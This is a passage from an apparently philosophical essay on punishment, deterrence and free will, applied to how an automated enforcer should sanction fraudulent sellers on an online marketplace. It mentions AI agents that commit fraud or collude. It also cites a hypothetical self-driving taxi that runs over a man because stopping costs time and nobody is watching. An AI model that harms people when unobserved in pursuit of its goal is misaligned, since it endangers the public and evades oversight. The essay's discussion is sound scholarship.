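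Compatibilists reject the second step. They think the fraudster is responsible if she acted without threats, compulsion or the like, whatever made her dishonest. Strawson agrees that people can be responsible in that way, but denies that they can have "true" responsibility, the kind that would at least make sense of sending someone to hell for eternity. This makes his conclusion easier to defend but less useful against a moderate retributivist, who thinks that the fraudster deserves a six-month suspension and that nobody could deserve eternal torment. Hartman adds, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, that some common-sense ideas support the claim that responsibility requires creating oneself, while others contradict it. Still, the moderate retributivist has to explain why one person should suffer more than another, even for six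 months, if they differ only because that person had a worse start, which neither of them chose.

### How sure must a retributivist be?

In *Rejecting Retributivism*, Caruso adds an argument that needs only doubt about free will. Anyone who deliberately harms another person needs a justification that meets a high standard of proof. The retributivist's justification assumes that people have basic desert, but the arguments for basic desert face serious unresolved objections and so fall well short of that standard. Retributive punishment is therefore wrong for now, even if people turn out to have free will.

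Suppose a retributivist is 60% confident that wrongdoers have basic desert. She would not convict someone she thought 60% likely to be guilty. If she thinks harming a person who doesn't deserve it is ten times as bad as sparing one who does, she should punish on grounds of desert only if she is more than about 91% confident. At 60%, she could punish on those grounds only if she thought harming the undeserving person was less than one and a half times as bad as sparing the deserving one. Few retributivists think that, because they object so strongly to punishing the innocent.

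She might reply that standards of proof are for facts about the accused, and that courts can't wait for philosophers to agree, since every coercive law rests on some disputed moral claim. But we demand strong proof of guilt because a mistake would harm someone who doesn't deserve it, and a mistake about whether anyone deserves to suffer would do the same to more people. About one in twenty convictions is a mistake if each is 95% likely to be correct, whereas every punishment that relies on desert alone is a mistake if nobody has basic desert.

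Caruso's argument is therefore strong against serious burdens that have no other justification, such as punishing a fraudster who has retired. It is weaker against small burdens, because less harmful sanctions need less proof, and 60% confidence might be enough for a one-day suspension. Someone who punishes to deter and treats desert only as a limit can also restate that limit without basic desert, for instance by saying that nobody should face a penalty they had no fair chance to avoid.

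The same standard applies to whatever the sceptic proposes instead. If deliberate harm needs strong proof, then anyone who restricts a seller because she is dangerous needs strong proof of the danger.

### The quarantine model

Caruso's alternative, the public health–quarantine model, builds on an analogy from Pereboom. People who carry a dangerous disease are usually not responsible for catching it, but we may still quarantine them because others have a right to protect themselves. For the same reason, we may detain a dangerous criminal even if he doesn't deserve it.

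Pereboom and Caruso base their quarantine model on the right to harm someone in self-defence or in defence of others, which they think has broader appeal than consequentialism. This right also limits the enforcer, who must choose the least restrictive measure that protects the public. Caruso calls this the principle of least infringement. Just as a mild infection doesn't justify quarantine, some minor offences may justify no more than monitoring. Since we try to cure the people we quarantine, we should try to rehabilitate the people we detain. If someone has to stay confined indefinitely, nobody may make his life more miserable than safety requires.

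Caruso thinks the criminal justice system should use detention the way public health officials use quarantine, when prevention has failed. He would give priority to addressing causes of crime such as poverty, abuse, homelessness and untreated mental illness. He also thinks part of the justice system's job is to remove unjust inequalities, whereas most retributivists treat crime as a matter of individual responsibility.

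Restrictions of this kind aren't punishment, because the enforcer doesn't intend them to be burdensome and doesn't condemn anyone by imposing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists don't regard incapacitation as a punitive aim. Strictly, these restrictions aren't sanctions either, because the enforcer imposes them in response to the danger and treats the broken rule only as evidence of it.

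### What would happen to a fraudulent seller?

An AI enforcer built on this model would estimate how likely the charger fraudster is to cheat again and look for the mildest restriction that would prevent it. She could cheat her buyer because the marketplace paid her before delivery, so the enforcer would let her go on trading but hold each payment until the goods arrived. If she got around this with fake delivery records, closing her account might be the mildest measure left, and the enforcer could then close it. It would refund the buyer either way.

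The enforcer would also have to tell her what the restriction was for and what would end it, such as 50 confirmed deliveries, and then lift it once she met that condition. To prevent this kind of fraud, the marketplace could hold payments for all new sellers, so that cheating was rarely profitable. It could also find out why sellers cheat. If many do so because the marketplace's fees fall due before their buyers' money arrives, changing the due date might prevent more fraud than suspending sellers would.

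It would not suspend her for six months as a warning to others or because the buyer wanted her to suffer. It would take no more from her honest sales than she owed the buyer. If she had retired and could no longer cheat anyone, it would only secure the refund.

The fraudster's intentions would still matter, but only as evidence of what she might do next. An honest seller who failed to deliver because her supplier went out of business may be just as likely to fail again if she relies on a similar supplier. The enforcer would then hold both sellers' payments on the same terms, which many people would find unfair to the honest one. A sceptic can answer that the restriction doesn't accuse her of anything, but she may not see the difference if both accounts carry the same notice.

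### People who are dangerous but have done nothing

The state can quarantine a disease carrier who has broken no rule. If danger justifies detention, it seems the state could also lock up people who have committed no crime, for as long as they remain dangerous. A retributivist can rule this out at once, because these people have done nothing to deserve it.

Caruso can answer that detention will seldom be the least restrictive measure for someone who has only been predicted to offend, because predictions of crime are often wrong and help or monitoring will usually be enough. This is a good reason to restrict very few people in advance, but if predictions became very accurate, the model would allow more detention of people who had done nothing. Most quarantines also end within weeks, when the carrier recovers or tests negative, but no comparable test can show whether someone is still inclined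 to commit fraud.

Software that scores every new account and restricts sellers who resemble past fraudsters will restrict many honest sellers, who then have no breach to dispute and no obvious way to show that they are safe. A marketplace could avoid this by requiring a proven breach before it restricts any individual seller. The sceptic can support this rule as a protection that everyone has reason to want, without saying that sellers who commit a breach deserve to be restricted.

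### Respect for persons

Retributivists such as John Lemos argue that the capacity for moral responsibility gives people a special dignity. Punishing someone as he deserves treats him as a person who made a choice, while detaining him because he is dangerous seems to treat him as a faulty object. Without desert, there may also be no limit to how harshly he can be treated.

Caruso replies that his model also sets a limit, since it rules out any restriction beyond what the danger requires. He also argues that belief in desert has a poor record of protecting people. The United States, where belief in individual responsibility is strong, imprisoned more than 700 people per 100,000 by the figures he cites, compared with around 70 in Norway, Sweden and Finland. In a 2014 survey, 57% of Americans rejected the idea that forces outside our control determine success in life, compared with 31% of Germans.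 But the survey didn't include the three Nordic countries, and it asked about success, not crime. In Britain, 55% rejected the idea, yet Britain imprisons a far smaller share of its people than the United States does.

Caruso describes better evidence, an experiment by Azim Shariff and colleagues. Some participants read a passage that rejected free will, and others read something unrelated. All then chose a prison sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. In the story, treatment had already made him safe, and more time in prison would deter nobody. Those who had read the sceptical passage recommended about five years on average, and the others about ten. So doubts about free will seem to make people less harsh, at least in hypothetical cases. But Lemos also worries about how an enforcer regards the person it is judging. A seller who says "I didn't mean to" wants the enforcer to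 judge what she did, and an enforcer that treats her words only as data for a risk estimate misses this.

### Deterrence and funishment

The quarantine model lets an enforcer do only what is needed to contain the person in question. A fraudster who expects at worst a refund and a hold on future payments risks very little by trying once. Sceptics can reply that any restriction deters to some extent, because people dislike being restricted, and that the enforcer gets this effect without making an example of anyone, but nothing ensures that the effect will be large enough.

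Saul Smilansky thinks the sceptic's position is much worse than this. In *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, he argues that anyone who denies free will but wants to be just must replace punishment with what he calls "funishment". Detention is a severe hardship, and people don't deserve it for something that wasn't ultimately under their control. Justice then requires generous compensation, so their confinement would have to be as pleasant as possible. But pleasant prisons would deter far fewer people, so there would be more crime, more victims and more people to confine in comfort at public expense. Smilansky calls this a practical reductio because nobody could seriously contemplate living by the view. Ferzan (2011), in *Does Hard Determinism Require “Funishment” Instead of Punishment?*, finds the argument rigorous and notes that Smilansky defends each step that a reader might doubt, including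 why crime would become attractive.

A defender of quarantine can question how much compensation justice requires. We owe people in quarantine decent food, medical care and perhaps their lost wages, but hardly anyone thinks we owe them a luxury hotel. If the right of self-protection permits the restriction, imposing it isn't an injustice that requires full compensation. Smilansky can answer that quarantine is usually short, and that 20 years of confinement takes away most of what makes a life good. He seems right that the state would then owe a great deal. This would make scepticism expensive to put into practice, but it could still be true. In more recent work, Smilansky argues on broader grounds that giving up desert in practice would be a dangerous and irresponsible gamble.

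Funishment is much less of a problem for a marketplace. A prison takes away nearly all of a person's freedom to stop him misusing a small part of it, whereas a marketplace can take away only a seller's ability to collect money before she delivers. It doesn't owe her compensation, because she had no right to advance payment. The objection still applies if the only effective restriction is a permanent ban and the seller depends on the marketplace for her living.

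### Agents that someone designed

AI agents resemble the Plum whom manipulators programmed in advance, because developers deliberately shape what they value and how they reason. For this reason, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) conclude in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that robots can't be morally responsible. They assume for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values, but argue that it still wouldn't be responsible, because engineering someone's values is too much like manipulation. Letting the robot learn for itself wouldn't make it responsible either, because it needs some goal before it can learn anything. If designers supplied that goal and the robot can't get rid of it, everything it learns depends on their choice.

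One reply is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a man who adopts the values of his tyrannical soldier father, becomes a mercenary, and later gives up nearly everything he believed in to work for peace. They doubt that a robot could reject its basic goals in this way. This is a soft-line reply, and Pereboom would say that this difference between the man and the robot doesn't matter. If he is right, neither AI agents nor humans have basic desert.

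Gudmunsen, in *Designing responsible agents*, disagrees with Hakli and Mäkelä and argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories make such agents much harder to build. The choice of theory affects which agents have an excuse. If Ernie is excused because Diana planned his particular act, the same excuse wouldn't cover a shopping agent that takes to fraud, since its developer usually didn't plan the fraud. On Hakli and Mäkelä's view the agent would still have an excuse, because they don't require that anyone intended the result.

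Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, separate blame from desert. They describe a self-driving taxi whose only goal is profit and which runs over a man lying in a dark lane because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. They argue that the taxi's conduct is ruthless, just as a human driver's would be, and that disapproval is fitting wherever the ruthlessness came from. But they take no position on whether any AI system could deserve harm. If they are right, an enforcer could truthfully describe a trading agent's conduct as deceitful and restrict the agent until its developers had fixed it. The deceit alone would not justify making the restriction harsher or longer than the fix required.

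## When do a sanction's effects justify it, and how large should it be?

Holding a fraudster's payments protects her next buyers but gives other sellers little reason to stay honest. Consequentialists about punishment think an enforcer may impose an extra burden if it prevents more harm than it causes.

Jeremy Bentham gave the view its classic form in 1789. In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he claims that "all punishment in itself is evil" and that a legislator should use it only to prevent a greater evil. Unlike Moore, who counts the suffering of the guilty as a good, Bentham counts it as a harm, like the suffering of their victims. The punisher therefore has to show what the punishment achieves.

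Bentham describes four cases in which punishment is unjustified. It is groundless when the act did no harm on balance, for instance because the supposed victim freely agreed to it. It can't work on people who had no way of knowing the rule or didn't realise what they were doing. It is unprofitable when it causes more misery than it prevents, and needless when a milder measure, such as instruction, would work as well. A marketplace that fines sellers under a secret rule doesn't deter them from breaking it, and its fines for oversized orders are needless if its software could reject those orders.

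Sanctions also harm people other than the offender. Bentham includes the frustration of people who obey the rule, the fear felt by those who have broken it, and the distress of offenders' families. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, add that a fine on a firm often falls on shareholders and customers who had no part in the offence.

### Deterrence, incapacitation and reform

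According to Bentham, a punishment can prevent offences by changing what the offender wants to do, by taking away his power to do it, or by discouraging other people through his example. He thinks the example usually matters most, because far more people are tempted to commit an offence than have already committed it. He also notes that victims enjoy seeing offenders suffer. A punishment may as well provide that satisfaction if it doesn't have to be more severe to do so, but he thinks the victims' pleasure never equals the offender's pain, so it can't justify a punishment alone.

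An enforcer needs to know which of these effects it wants, because they call for sanctions of different sizes. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a ban meant to incapacitate should continue for as long as the harm it prevents exceeds its cost, however hard it was to catch the offender. A fine meant to deter should be larger when offenders are harder to catch. If the charger fraudster has retired, incapacitating or reforming her achieves nothing, and only the effect on other sellers could justify doing more than securing the refund.

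Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that incapacitation, like quarantine, could justify locking up a dangerous person who has committed no crime, but they add that a past offence is often the best evidence of danger.

### How large a penalty deters?

The economist Gary Becker revived Bentham's approach in a 1968 article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). The article assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in another way. Offenders can have the same motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose. On this assumption, we can calculate how large a penalty has to be to deter an offence.

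Suppose a seller advertises a good charger and ships a worse one. She saves $10, which is her gain, *g*. The buyer loses $25, which is the harm, *h*. The marketplace catches one in five sellers who do this, so the probability of detection, *p*, is 0.2. Let *S* be everything she loses if the marketplace catches her, including any refund. Cheating then costs her *pS* on average, and she has nothing to gain from it if

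*pS* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *S* ≥ *g*/*p*.

Here *S* must be at least 10/0.2, or $50. A refund alone wouldn't deter her, because paying back $25 one time in five costs her only $5 on average. In his next chapter, *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, Bentham gives this as the reason nobody thinks simple compensation is enough punishment for theft.

A $50 penalty deters this seller but not one who would save $15 by the same trick. To illustrate the problem, Bentham cites Anglo-Saxon laws that set a fixed price on killing, 200 shillings for a peasant and 7,200 for the king, so an heir who wanted the throne sooner could kill the king and pay.

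A marketplace rarely knows how much each seller stands to gain from cheating, but it may have a better idea of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend a fine of *h*/*p*, the harm divided by the probability of being caught, so that the average fine per act of cheating equals the harm. In the example, the fine is 25/0.2, or $125, and a seller will cheat only if she gains more than $25. If imposing the fine costs the marketplace something, it should add that cost to the fine.

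| Chance of catching a cheat | Least penalty that deters a $10 gain | Penalty that charges the full $25 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50 | $125 |
| 80% | $12.50 | $31.25 |

Polinsky and Shavell accept that a few sellers will still break the rule at the higher penalty, because those sellers gain more than others lose. This makes sense for some rules. A seller who ships an ordinary order a day late so that she can first send a part to a hospital may well do more good than harm. It makes much less sense for fraud. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubts that society places any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. If a fraudster's gain doesn't count either, the aim should be to deter every seller the marketplace has the resources to deter. If no seller could gain more than $10, a $50 penalty would achieve that, and Bentham's rule against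 punishing more than necessary would forbid a $125 penalty.

As the table shows, quadrupling the chance of detection cuts both penalties to a quarter. This is probably the best argument for automated monitoring, since an enforcer that catches more violators can punish each of them less. But the sellers have to know that detection has improved because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, people respond to the chance they perceive. If sellers still think the marketplace catches one cheat in five, a $12.50 penalty seems to cost them $2.50 on average, and they will keep cheating until they learn otherwise. Bentham would also increase a punishment that comes long after the offence, so an enforcer that acts within hours can be milder for that reason too.

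Bentham expected critics to object that people driven by passion don't calculate. He replied that everyone calculates to some extent, and that people do so most when they want money. If he is right, his theory fits market offences better than crimes of rage. It might fit trading software better still. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs colluded less as the penalty rose, though the experimenters had built that penalty directly into the programs' learning rule.

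### What mistakes do to deterrence

If every seller calculated like this and the penalty was high enough, nobody would cheat, and any penalty the marketplace imposed would fall on an honest seller by mistake. The severity of the penalty therefore matters a lot to honest sellers.

Let *f* be the chance that the marketplace penalises a seller who complied. Complying then costs her *fS* on average, while cheating brings her *g* and costs her *pS*. She does at least as well by complying if

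(*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ *g*.

A penalty deters through the difference between a cheat's chance of paying it, *p*, and an honest seller's, *f*. If cheating is worth $10 and *p* is 0.2, the smallest penalty that deters is $50 when *f* is zero, about $55.60 when *f* is 0.02, and $100 when *f* is 0.1. If *f* is also 0.2, no penalty deters anyone, because honest sellers are as likely to pay as cheats. Stigler likewise concludes that convicting innocent people encourages crime.

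With *f* at 0.02, the marketplace wrongly penalises 20 of every 1,000 honest sellers. At $55.60 each, these penalties cost honest sellers an average of $1.11, so a seller who makes only $1 on a charger would do better to leave. Polinsky and Shavell warn that wrongful convictions discourage useful activity in this way, and that fear of them can lead people to take excessive precautions. If the marketplace caught 80% of cheats with the same error rate, the penalty could fall to about $12.80, which would reduce the average cost to honest sellers to 26 cents.

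That only works if detection improves because the evidence improves. Suppose the marketplace instead starts to act on weaker evidence, so that it catches 30% of cheats but also penalises 12% of honest sellers. The difference is still 0.18 and the necessary penalty is still $55.60, but 120 honest sellers in every 1,000 now pay it instead of 20. The share of cheats caught is therefore a misleading measure of the system, because it rises by 50% while deterrence stays the same.

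Stigler criticized a similar habit in government. In its report for 1966, the US Federal Trade Commission told Congress how many fur and textile plants it had inspected and how many cases it had settled, but these counts don't show whether it was enforcing the right amount. He also thought enforcement agencies paid too little attention to the costs they imposed on others, and that the state should in principle reimburse people whom it charged and then acquitted. A marketplace has the same incentive to ignore such costs, since a wrongly suspended seller's lost income doesn't appear in the marketplace's accounts.

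### Why not check rarely and fine heavily?

Under the condition *pS* ≥ *g*, it seems the marketplace could run far fewer checks if it raised the fine. If it caught only 2% of cheats and fined each of them $500, cheating would still cost $10 on average.

Becker works this out for society as a whole. In his model, the total loss from crime is

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpSO*.

*O* is the number of offences, *D* is the harm they do minus what offenders gain, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the loss from the punishments. The coefficient *b* is about zero for a fine, because someone else receives the money, and more than one for prison, which costs taxpayers money as well as hurting the prisoner. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving *p* and doubling *S* leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on policing. The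 loss is therefore smallest when *p* is close to zero and *S* is very large.

Becker accepts a view common among people with experience of the courts, that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this would mean that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range, and prefer a small chance of a huge penalty to a good chance of a moderate one. Checking such offenders less and fining them more would increase crime. If people dislike risk, a small chance of a heavy fine deters them well, but Polinsky and Shavell say that bearing this risk is also a serious burden, so the best fine may be well below the maximum.

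Offenders also have limited assets. A seller with $100 in her account can't lose $500, so a 2% chance of detection would cost her $2 on average. To deter a gain of $10, the marketplace would have to catch at least 10% of cheats. When an agent can't pay, Polinsky and Shavell propose fining the principal, who usually has more money and will then have a reason to supervise the agent. This seems the obvious course for a software agent that owns nothing, unless the principal has already deposited a bond.

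Rare checks also make mistakes more damaging. If the marketplace still fined 2% of honest sellers while catching only 2% of cheats, the fines would deter nobody, because cheating would not raise a seller's chance of being fined. If wrongful fines fell in proportion to the number of checks, to 0.2%, the fine would have to be about $556. The average cost to honest sellers would still be $1.11, but it would fall on two in every 1,000 instead of 20, and a fine that large might put those two out of business.

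This doesn't mean the marketplace should try to catch everyone. Stigler says a society has to give up on complete enforcement because enforcement is expensive, and Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, makes the same point about acts with no redeeming value, such as tax evasion. Software makes checks cheaper, but they can also do harm. A marketplace that read every seller's private messages would catch more cheats, but all the honest sellers would lose privacy.

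Getting violators to report themselves may be cheaper. With a $125 penalty and a one-in-five chance of detection, a seller who has cheated expects to lose $25. If the marketplace charges $24 to those who confess, she does better by confessing, though she would still have done better not to cheat. The buyer also learns about the bad charger sooner. Competition authorities offer larger discounts to break up cartels. Idowu and colleagues say the truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to, and they suggest similar immunity for the first AI agent to report collusion.

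The model supports penalties that rise with each offence only under some conditions. If the first penalty already equalled the full harm, Polinsky and Shavell say, a larger one for the second offence would deter too much. But enforcers usually stop short of full deterrence to save money, and then rising penalties can help. A seller who already has one violation has more to lose from another, and her record suggests that she may be harder to deter than most. A program's record might predict its behaviour even better than a person's, as long as nobody has altered the program since.

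### Leaving a reason not to do worse

Heavy penalties for small offences can encourage people to commit larger ones. Stigler observes that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Similarly, Bentham argues that if the punishment for giving ten blows is no greater than for giving five, the last five go unpunished. Penalising worse offences more gives people who offend anyway a reason to do less harm, an effect economists call marginal deterrence.

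Suppose a small fraud gains a seller $10, a large one gains her $30, and the marketplace catches 20% of both. If it fines every fraudster $100, either fraud costs her $20 in fines on average, so only the large one is profitable. Fining her $50 for the small fraud and $150 for the large one would remove the average profit from both.

But if she can't lose more than $120, the large fraud will leave her $6 ahead on average, however high the official fine is. The marketplace could make the small fraud equally attractive by cutting its fine to $20. A slightly lower fine would get her to choose the small fraud, but it would also tempt sellers who would never have tried the large one. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this conflict between deterring worse offences and deterring offences altogether. A better solution, which they also mention, is to look harder for the worse offence. If the marketplace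 caught 25% of large frauds, a $120 fine would cost her $30 on average and remove the profit. Software can easily run extra checks on large orders.

A permanent ban is often the harshest penalty a platform can impose on a seller. If it bans sellers for a misleading photograph, it has no harsher penalty left to discourage them from taking money for goods that don't exist.

### Framing an innocent seller

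The objections to wrongful penalties so far have been that they weaken deterrence and cost honest people money. Many critics of consequentialism think these effects are not what makes such penalties wrong. If framing an innocent person would prevent enough crime, a consequentialist seems bound to approve of it.

Imagine that fraud is spreading through a marketplace of 10,000 sellers and the staff can't find the culprits. They pick an honest seller, fabricate evidence against her and announce her ban. She loses $1,000, but the announcement prevents 100 frauds, which saves buyers $2,500. The false-positive term doesn't protect her, because one extra mistake raises *f* by only 0.0001. Sellers who believe the announcement won't count it as a mistake and will think that *p* has gone up.

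Bentham thought that effects alone could explain why we excuse people who couldn't have acted otherwise. Threats can't influence them, so he concluded that punishing them is useless. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, endorses Hart's answer that this doesn't follow, because punishing someone whom no threat could have influenced may still deter other people. For example, penalising the honest charger seller whose supplier collapsed could deter fraudsters, who would then know that they couldn't escape a penalty by inventing a supplier.

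Some consequentialists accept that framing an innocent person would be right if it had the best results. A more common reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that such cases are extremely rare and that no official could be trusted to recognise them. The philosopher John Rawls developed this reply by separating the justification of a practice from decisions within it. We may choose the rules of punishment for their good effects, but one of the best rules may require officials to punish only the guilty, without asking in each case what would do the most good.

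This reply is stronger when the enforcer is software. A human official might frame someone once and never tell anyone, but a program that frames a seller whenever the expected benefits are high enough will do so wherever it runs. Its developers would know, and others could find out. Once sellers knew, a ban would no longer convince them that the banned seller had cheated, and they would have to count the framed sellers in *f*.

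The critic will answer that the framed seller's protection still depends on how likely the secret is to get out. If it never would, framing her would be right, even though she would have the same complaint.

Hart had a different objection to Rawls. As Gardner explains, Hart agreed that an extreme emergency could justify punishing an innocent person. But he thought this would sacrifice something different in kind from the good we hoped to achieve, whereas a utilitarian would see only a smaller amount of welfare given up for a larger one. Gardner thinks Hart missed Rawls's point. For Rawls, a rule is itself a reason to act, so we can have reason to regret breaking it even if it exists only to promote welfare. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Hart. The staff should also regret wronging a particular seller, and the rule's usefulness to everyone else doesn't explain why breaking it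 wrongs that seller.

### Exemplary penalties and using people as means

The formula *h*/*p* also raises a problem about the guilty. At a 20% detection rate, a seller who did $25 of harm pays $125, so she is in effect paying for four other cheats whom the marketplace missed.

Bentham defended something like this for habitual offenders. People who forge coins have probably done so many times before, so he thought the punishment should outweigh the profit from the earlier offences too, though he admitted that this was severe. His reasoning makes some sense for a seller who cheats every week and is penalized one time in five, because over a year her penalties roughly match the harm she does. But it can't justify the same penalty for someone who cheated once, because the enforcer would have to assume other frauds that nobody has proved.

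Better detection also eases this problem. With an 80% chance of detection, the seller pays $31.25 for $25 of harm, and hardly anyone would call that making an example of her. As *p* approaches one, people who want penalties to be proportionate to the offence will disagree less with people who want them to deter.

Polinsky and Shavell treat fairness as an opinion that people hold. They argue that if the public dislikes very high fines, an enforcer should lower them and adjust the number of checks. This gives the seller no protection if the public enjoys seeing her ruined. Her complaint is that the penalty is unfair to her, whatever other people think of it.

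Kantians object that deterrence uses offenders merely as means to other people's safety. Hegel complained that it treats a man like a dog, because it threatens him instead of giving him moral reasons to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One is that a system of deterrence treats everyone alike as a possible offender. Another is that lawmakers can declare an act wrong and add a penalty for people who aren't moved by the moral message.

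The Kantian objection is stronger when the target had less opportunity to avoid the sanction. A seller who knew about the $50 penalty and could easily have sent the right charger, but cheated anyway, has a weak complaint that the marketplace is merely using her. Her complaint is much stronger if the marketplace decides after catching her to charge $5,000 and publicise the case, because she had no warning of that. The framed seller has the strongest complaint, because she could not have avoided the penalty whatever she chose.

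### Hart's mixed theory

Hart builds on this idea of choice. He agrees with Bentham that the point of a system of punishment is to prevent wrongdoing, and that suffering is never good in itself. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he calls retributivism "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy" that combines two evils, wickedness and suffering, into something good. But he holds that only someone who has voluntarily broken a rule may be punished, even if punishing someone else would prevent more crime.

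Hart gives a separate reason for this limit. As Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2019* (2019) explains, he thought a society could fairly enforce its laws only if people had an opportunity to avoid punishment. They have that opportunity only if the society punishes only mentally competent people, and only for what they did voluntarily. He also thought a society that values individual freedom has a special reason to adopt this limit, because people can plan their lives and largely control whether the state interferes with them if punishment depends on their choices.

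According to notes on mixed theories from Pomona College, Hart holds that punishment requires both good effects and an actual offence, and that neither is enough alone. A marketplace that followed him could fine the charger fraudster to deter others, even after she had retired. It could not fine the seller whose supplier had collapsed without warning, however many false excuses this would discourage, and it could not frame anyone. It would also have to avoid excessive penalties for the guilty, and giving sellers a chance to avoid a penalty isn't enough to show that its size is fair. If a marketplace announced that it would take a seller's life savings for a late parcel, the penalty would be outrageous even though every seller had a chance to avoid it.

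Some critics found Hart's limit irrational. Barbara Wootton, a social scientist, argued that if the aim is to prevent harm, it makes no sense to consider whether an offender was guilty or had an excuse. She thought the state should instead find out who is dangerous and what would stop them. Software that restricts new accounts because they resemble those of past fraudsters does roughly this. Hart replied that people in such a system could no longer avoid interference by obeying the rules.

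### Does the mixed theory need free will?

Hart limits who may be punished on the ground that people should first have a fair opportunity to comply. A seller had that opportunity if she knew the rule, understood what she was doing and could have sent the right charger had she decided to. She may have had it even if determinism is true. Hart's reason doesn't appeal to basic desert, which free-will sceptics reject, so they don't have to reject the limit.

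A sceptic will ask how fair the opportunity was. In Strawson's view, whether the seller used it depended on what she was already like, and she didn't choose that. Two sellers may both know the rule, but one finds honesty easy while the other is desperate for money and has never been good at resisting temptation. A defender of Hart can reply that the limit gives both sellers more control over what happens to them than they would have if the marketplace penalised people at random or according to a risk score, and that it doesn't have to make their chances equal. The limit also doesn't imply that the desperate seller deserves to suffer. But if the marketplace could cheaply give her a better chance, for instance with a reminder before the deadline or an advance on her next sale, it would have a strong reason to do so before relying on penalties.

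The part of Hart's theory that aims at good effects is harder for a sceptic to accept. It would penalise the retired fraudster to deter others, but the quarantine model rests on a right of self-defence that covers only people who still pose a threat. Some philosophers try to extend self-defence to cover deterrence. They argue that a community may protect itself by threatening penalties, and that it must carry them out to keep the threats credible. Others ask what rules reasonable people would agree to live under. Sellers who all bought as well as sold might well accept a $12.50 penalty for sending the wrong charger, because they could nearly always avoid it and it would protect them from cheats. Neither argument assumes that anyone has basic desert.

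Both assume that the penalty works, so Caruso's demand for strong proof applies to the deterrer as much as to the retributivist. The calculations for the charger seller assumed that sellers know the odds and respond to them. A marketplace that wants to ban people for life as a deterrent should have evidence from its own sellers that lifetime bans prevent more fraud than month-long suspensions.

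## Can an enforcer make credible threats without wanting revenge?

A penalty of the right size deters nobody if sellers doubt that the marketplace will impose it. Suppose the marketplace threatens to ban anyone who ships fake chargers, then catches its largest seller doing so. She has refunded every buyer and is unlikely to do it again, and no other seller will hear of the case. If the marketplace bans her, it will lose $10,000 a year in fees and its buyers will have less choice. An enforcer that looks only at effects should let her off. But if she predicted this before she shipped the chargers, the threat gave her no reason to be honest.

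An enforcer that wanted her to suffer would ban her anyway, and if she knew this, she would take the threat seriously. So vengefulness seems useful even to people who see no value in revenge itself. Whether an enforcer needs it depends on what else can make a threat believable.

### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes two kinds of threat. A firm that threatens to cut its prices if a rival does may only be announcing what it would do anyway. But a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour does not want to strike, even after the employer refuses. It still has a reason to commit itself in advance, because if the threat works there will be no strike. For the same reason, Schelling says, a threat is too large to deter only if its size makes people disbelieve it.

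People can commit themselves in several ways to an act they would rather not perform. They can stake their reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. They can also give up the power to stop. For example, if a driver speeds up until he can't brake in time, another driver who sees this has to give way. Or they can pretend to want revenge so badly that they would accept a loss to get it, though Schelling thinks this option is "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful".

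According to *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), these questions about commitment influenced the economist Reinhard Selten, who went on to study which threats are credible. His best-known example, described in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986), is a chain with shops in 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and they decide in turn whether to open a shop. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and he earns 1 elsewhere. If he opens a shop and the chain tolerates him, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war, both earn nothing.

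*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain store that faces a potential competitor in each of 20 towns, one town after another. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter. It would earn 2 by tolerating the competitor and 0 by starting a price war, so it will tolerate him, and he will open. Since everyone can foresee this, a price war in the 19th town wouldn't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. The chain therefore tolerates all 20 competitors and earns 40. Yet if it fought the first seven and deterred the next nine, it would earn 45 from those nine towns alone. Selten found this conflict between game theory and plausible behaviour disturbing.

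Later economists showed that deterrence is restored if competitors are even slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. In David Kreps and Robert Wilson's model, competitors think there is a slight chance that the chain profits from price wars. In Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's model, they think it may have no option but to fight. As Trockel explains, each price war makes competitors more confident that the chain is of such a kind. Even an ordinary chain therefore gains by fighting early on, and nearly all competitors stay out until the last few towns. The ordinary chain's reputation depends on the possibility that it is one of these other kinds.

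A marketplace has an advantage over the chain, because it has no known last seller from whom the reasoning could start.

### Kavka's paradoxes

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asks whether a good person could make such threats. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It must intend to carry out the threat, since its rival's spies would probably discover a bluff. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, which the nation knows would be wrong.

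Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. Someone can probably prevent a terrible injustice only by intending to harm innocent people if it happens, and the intention would very likely work. The threatened harm is about as great as the harm it would prevent, or smaller. And if the threat failed, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out. He draws three paradoxes from such cases:

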